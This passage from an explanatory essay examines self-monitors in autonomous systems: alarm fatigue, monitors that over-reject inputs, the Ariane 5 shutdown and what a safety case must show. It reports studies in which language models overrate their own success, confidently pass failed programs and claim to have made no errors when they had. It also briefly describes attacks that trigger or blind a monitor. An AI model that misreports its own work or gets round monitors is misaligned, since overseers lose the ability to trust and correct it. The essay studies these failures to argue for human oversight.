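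The regress therefore ends for some questions but not for others. If a car has detected a wall, one equation can establish whether it can still stop in time. Establishing whether the shape under a car is a person takes a learned recogniser, and nobody could plausibly claim that such a recogniser is perfect. Much of Bonnie Johnson's list, such as recognising unfamiliar situations, also seems to need learned software. Those capabilities can supplement a verified layer but can't replace it.

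### Alarm fatigue

The model's operator checks all 10,890 alerts with equal care, although 92% of them are false. People seldom check alerts this consistently when so many are false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, participants worked on a task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were real.

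If the model's operator did likewise and answered a random 8% of the alerts, they would fix about 71 errors instead of 855, and about 938 would remain. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that unreliable, but it shows how a good monitor can become nearly useless with no change to its software.

False alarms don't always make operators ignore real ones or respond to them late. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision alerts from American air traffic control, of which almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring real ones or responding later. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the alert. An operator who is already following the situation can have good grounds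 for dismissing a false alarm, but a remote assistant who has only just opened the video has less information to judge it by.

Designers can also relieve the operator by letting the machine reject doubtful inputs itself, but it may then reject usable inputs too. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway software. The third checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within the range the software was designed for. On ordinary test pictures, the combination reduced undetected errors from 20.2% of all pictures to 10.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all pictures.

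Most of that reduction came from using fewer pictures, since rejecting the same number at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12%. The system was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures the monitors accepted, only slightly less than the original 20.2%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

*Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues that machines which abstain whenever conditions change become too cautious and inactive to be practical. It proposes that they monitor safety directly, for example by measuring the distance to an obstacle, and try to restore usable data instead of abstaining. A car with a blurred camera image might sharpen it and continue slowly. This could reduce needless stops, but the restored image adds another possible source of error.

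### New faults and new ways to attack

A self-monitor is an extra component that can fail, or that can work as designed and still cause an accident. During the first Ariane 5 launch in June 1996, software in the rocket's navigation unit tried to store a number too large for the space provided. The unit detected the error and shut itself down, as designed. The backup, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute. The official inquiry blamed the decision to shut down, because the failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off and the error would otherwise have been harmless.

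An attacker may try to trigger the monitor. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. If a car stops when it can't interpret a situation, anyone who can confuse it can stop it. An attacker could also try to prevent the monitor from triggering. Dario and colleagues mention images maliciously altered too slightly for a person to notice, which can mislead a recogniser even though they resemble its training data.

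Designers can reduce both risks by limiting what the monitor may do. If it can only choose among a few verified responses, a fault or an intruder can't make it steer into a wall. Running it on separate hardware keeps a crash in its software from stopping the controller. Auto GCAS stays inactive when a component it needs has failed, but pilots then need to know that the protection is gone. A monitor that fails silently is in one respect worse than no monitor, because people may still be relying on it.

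### Do large AI models judge themselves accurately?

Recent work on large AI models suggests that companies should not stop having people check a self-monitoring machine just because the machine reports high confidence. Most of these models write programs or solve problems rather than control vehicles, but robots such as those in the KnowNo experiments already use language models to plan.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. For the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 9 (10.3%).

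The model had picked problems that it rated highly, so the list probably contained many that it had overrated, which makes the gap larger than it would be for a random sample. But a machine that acts alone whenever its confidence is high selects its decisions in the same way, so the experiment is reasonable evidence of the risk in that policy.

A system can remain overconfident even when it reviews finished work. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers built on the same models as the programmers predicted that 61–77% of the finished programs would work, but only 22–35% did. The reviewers were, if anything, slightly worse at separating successes from failures than models that had seen only the task, perhaps because plausible-looking programs raised their confidence. When told to look for bugs, the reviewers confidently passed 45% of the failed programs, down from 72%.

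*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave models physics problems set in invented worlds, then asked them to review their own work. In 67% to 83% of the trials where a model had made a mistake, it claimed to have made none. These figures come from three small sets of 6 to 15 trials each.

Small models are more worrying for cyber-physical systems because they are the ones that can run on a device with little computing power and a poor connection. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of the 32 successful.

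In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested what models do with such estimates. They offered each model programming jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The models chose roughly rationally given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so many models accepted too many jobs. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this was a failure of monitoring rather than control. After seeing the results of earlier jobs, some models, notably Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, turned down more work and earned more, though none lost its overconfidence entirely.

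Self-assessment may improve. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not generally better at it, though successive Claude models did improve. Samuel Johnson and colleagues advocate machine metacognition, but they accept that current models struggle to understand their own capabilities.

Still, a system's forecasts of its own success can be far too high and rank tasks usefully. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and only 5 of the other 70. If a company has enough staff to check a tenth of a machine's decisions, a ranking like this can help it choose which tenth. But the ranking can't show that the rest are safe to leave unchecked, because that depends on the actual error rate.

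Engineers can use known results to correct a system's confidence scores afterwards. For one of the models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a simple correction reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. The corrected scores were still poor at separating good programs from bad ones, and such a correction works only while the tasks stay similar. Deciding to remove human oversight therefore requires evidence from outside the system, such as a record of how often the decisions it didn't flag turned out to be wrong.

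### What a safety case would have to show

Rueß and Burton quote a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They recommend that engineers also search systematically for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument, and either remove each one or prove that it is irrelevant. For a self-monitor, the case would need to establish at least these claims:

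1. **The monitor catches errors that matter.** Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time may fail in exactly the 1% of cases where someone gets hurt.
2. **It does so in time, and the response works.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires both that the guards detect when the machine is about to leave its permitted limits and that the recovery brings it back.
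3. **The benefit exceeds the cost.** Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that fit this claim: the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains and the loss of useful operation.
4. **It doesn't fail together with what it monitors.** The evidence should include tests in fog, noise and other changed conditions, and a search for shared sensors, data, power supplies and assumptions.
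5. **People respond to it as the design assumes.** Ordinary operators should face the real alarm rate over a full shift, including long periods when every alert is false.
6. **A fault or an attack can't turn it into a hazard.** Engineers would have to show what happens when the monitor freezes, raises constant alarms or stays silent.

Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers should check the software with data that its developers did not use for training. The same rule makes sense for the monitor, since a team that overlooked a danger when building the monitor is likely to overlook it again when writing the tests.

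The hardest part of testing a monitor may be finding enough errors. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of one kind of error, testers need to see it catch 29 out of 29, and they need a larger sample if it misses any. A machine that errs once in 1,000 decisions will make 29 errors in about 29,000 decisions. But Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October 2023 could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, so 29 of them would take between 290 million and 2.9 billion miles. Nobody would want to wait for 29 such collisions, and even the lower figure is more than Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026.

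Developers therefore have to create most of the errors in a simulator or on a test track, and show in the safety case that these errors resemble real ones. The safety case also has to stay valid after the machine enters service. Hodge and colleagues want engineers to keep checking whether conditions still match its assumptions, and to return to the original specification if they don't. An update to the driving software can change which errors it makes, so developers may have to find some of the 29 again.
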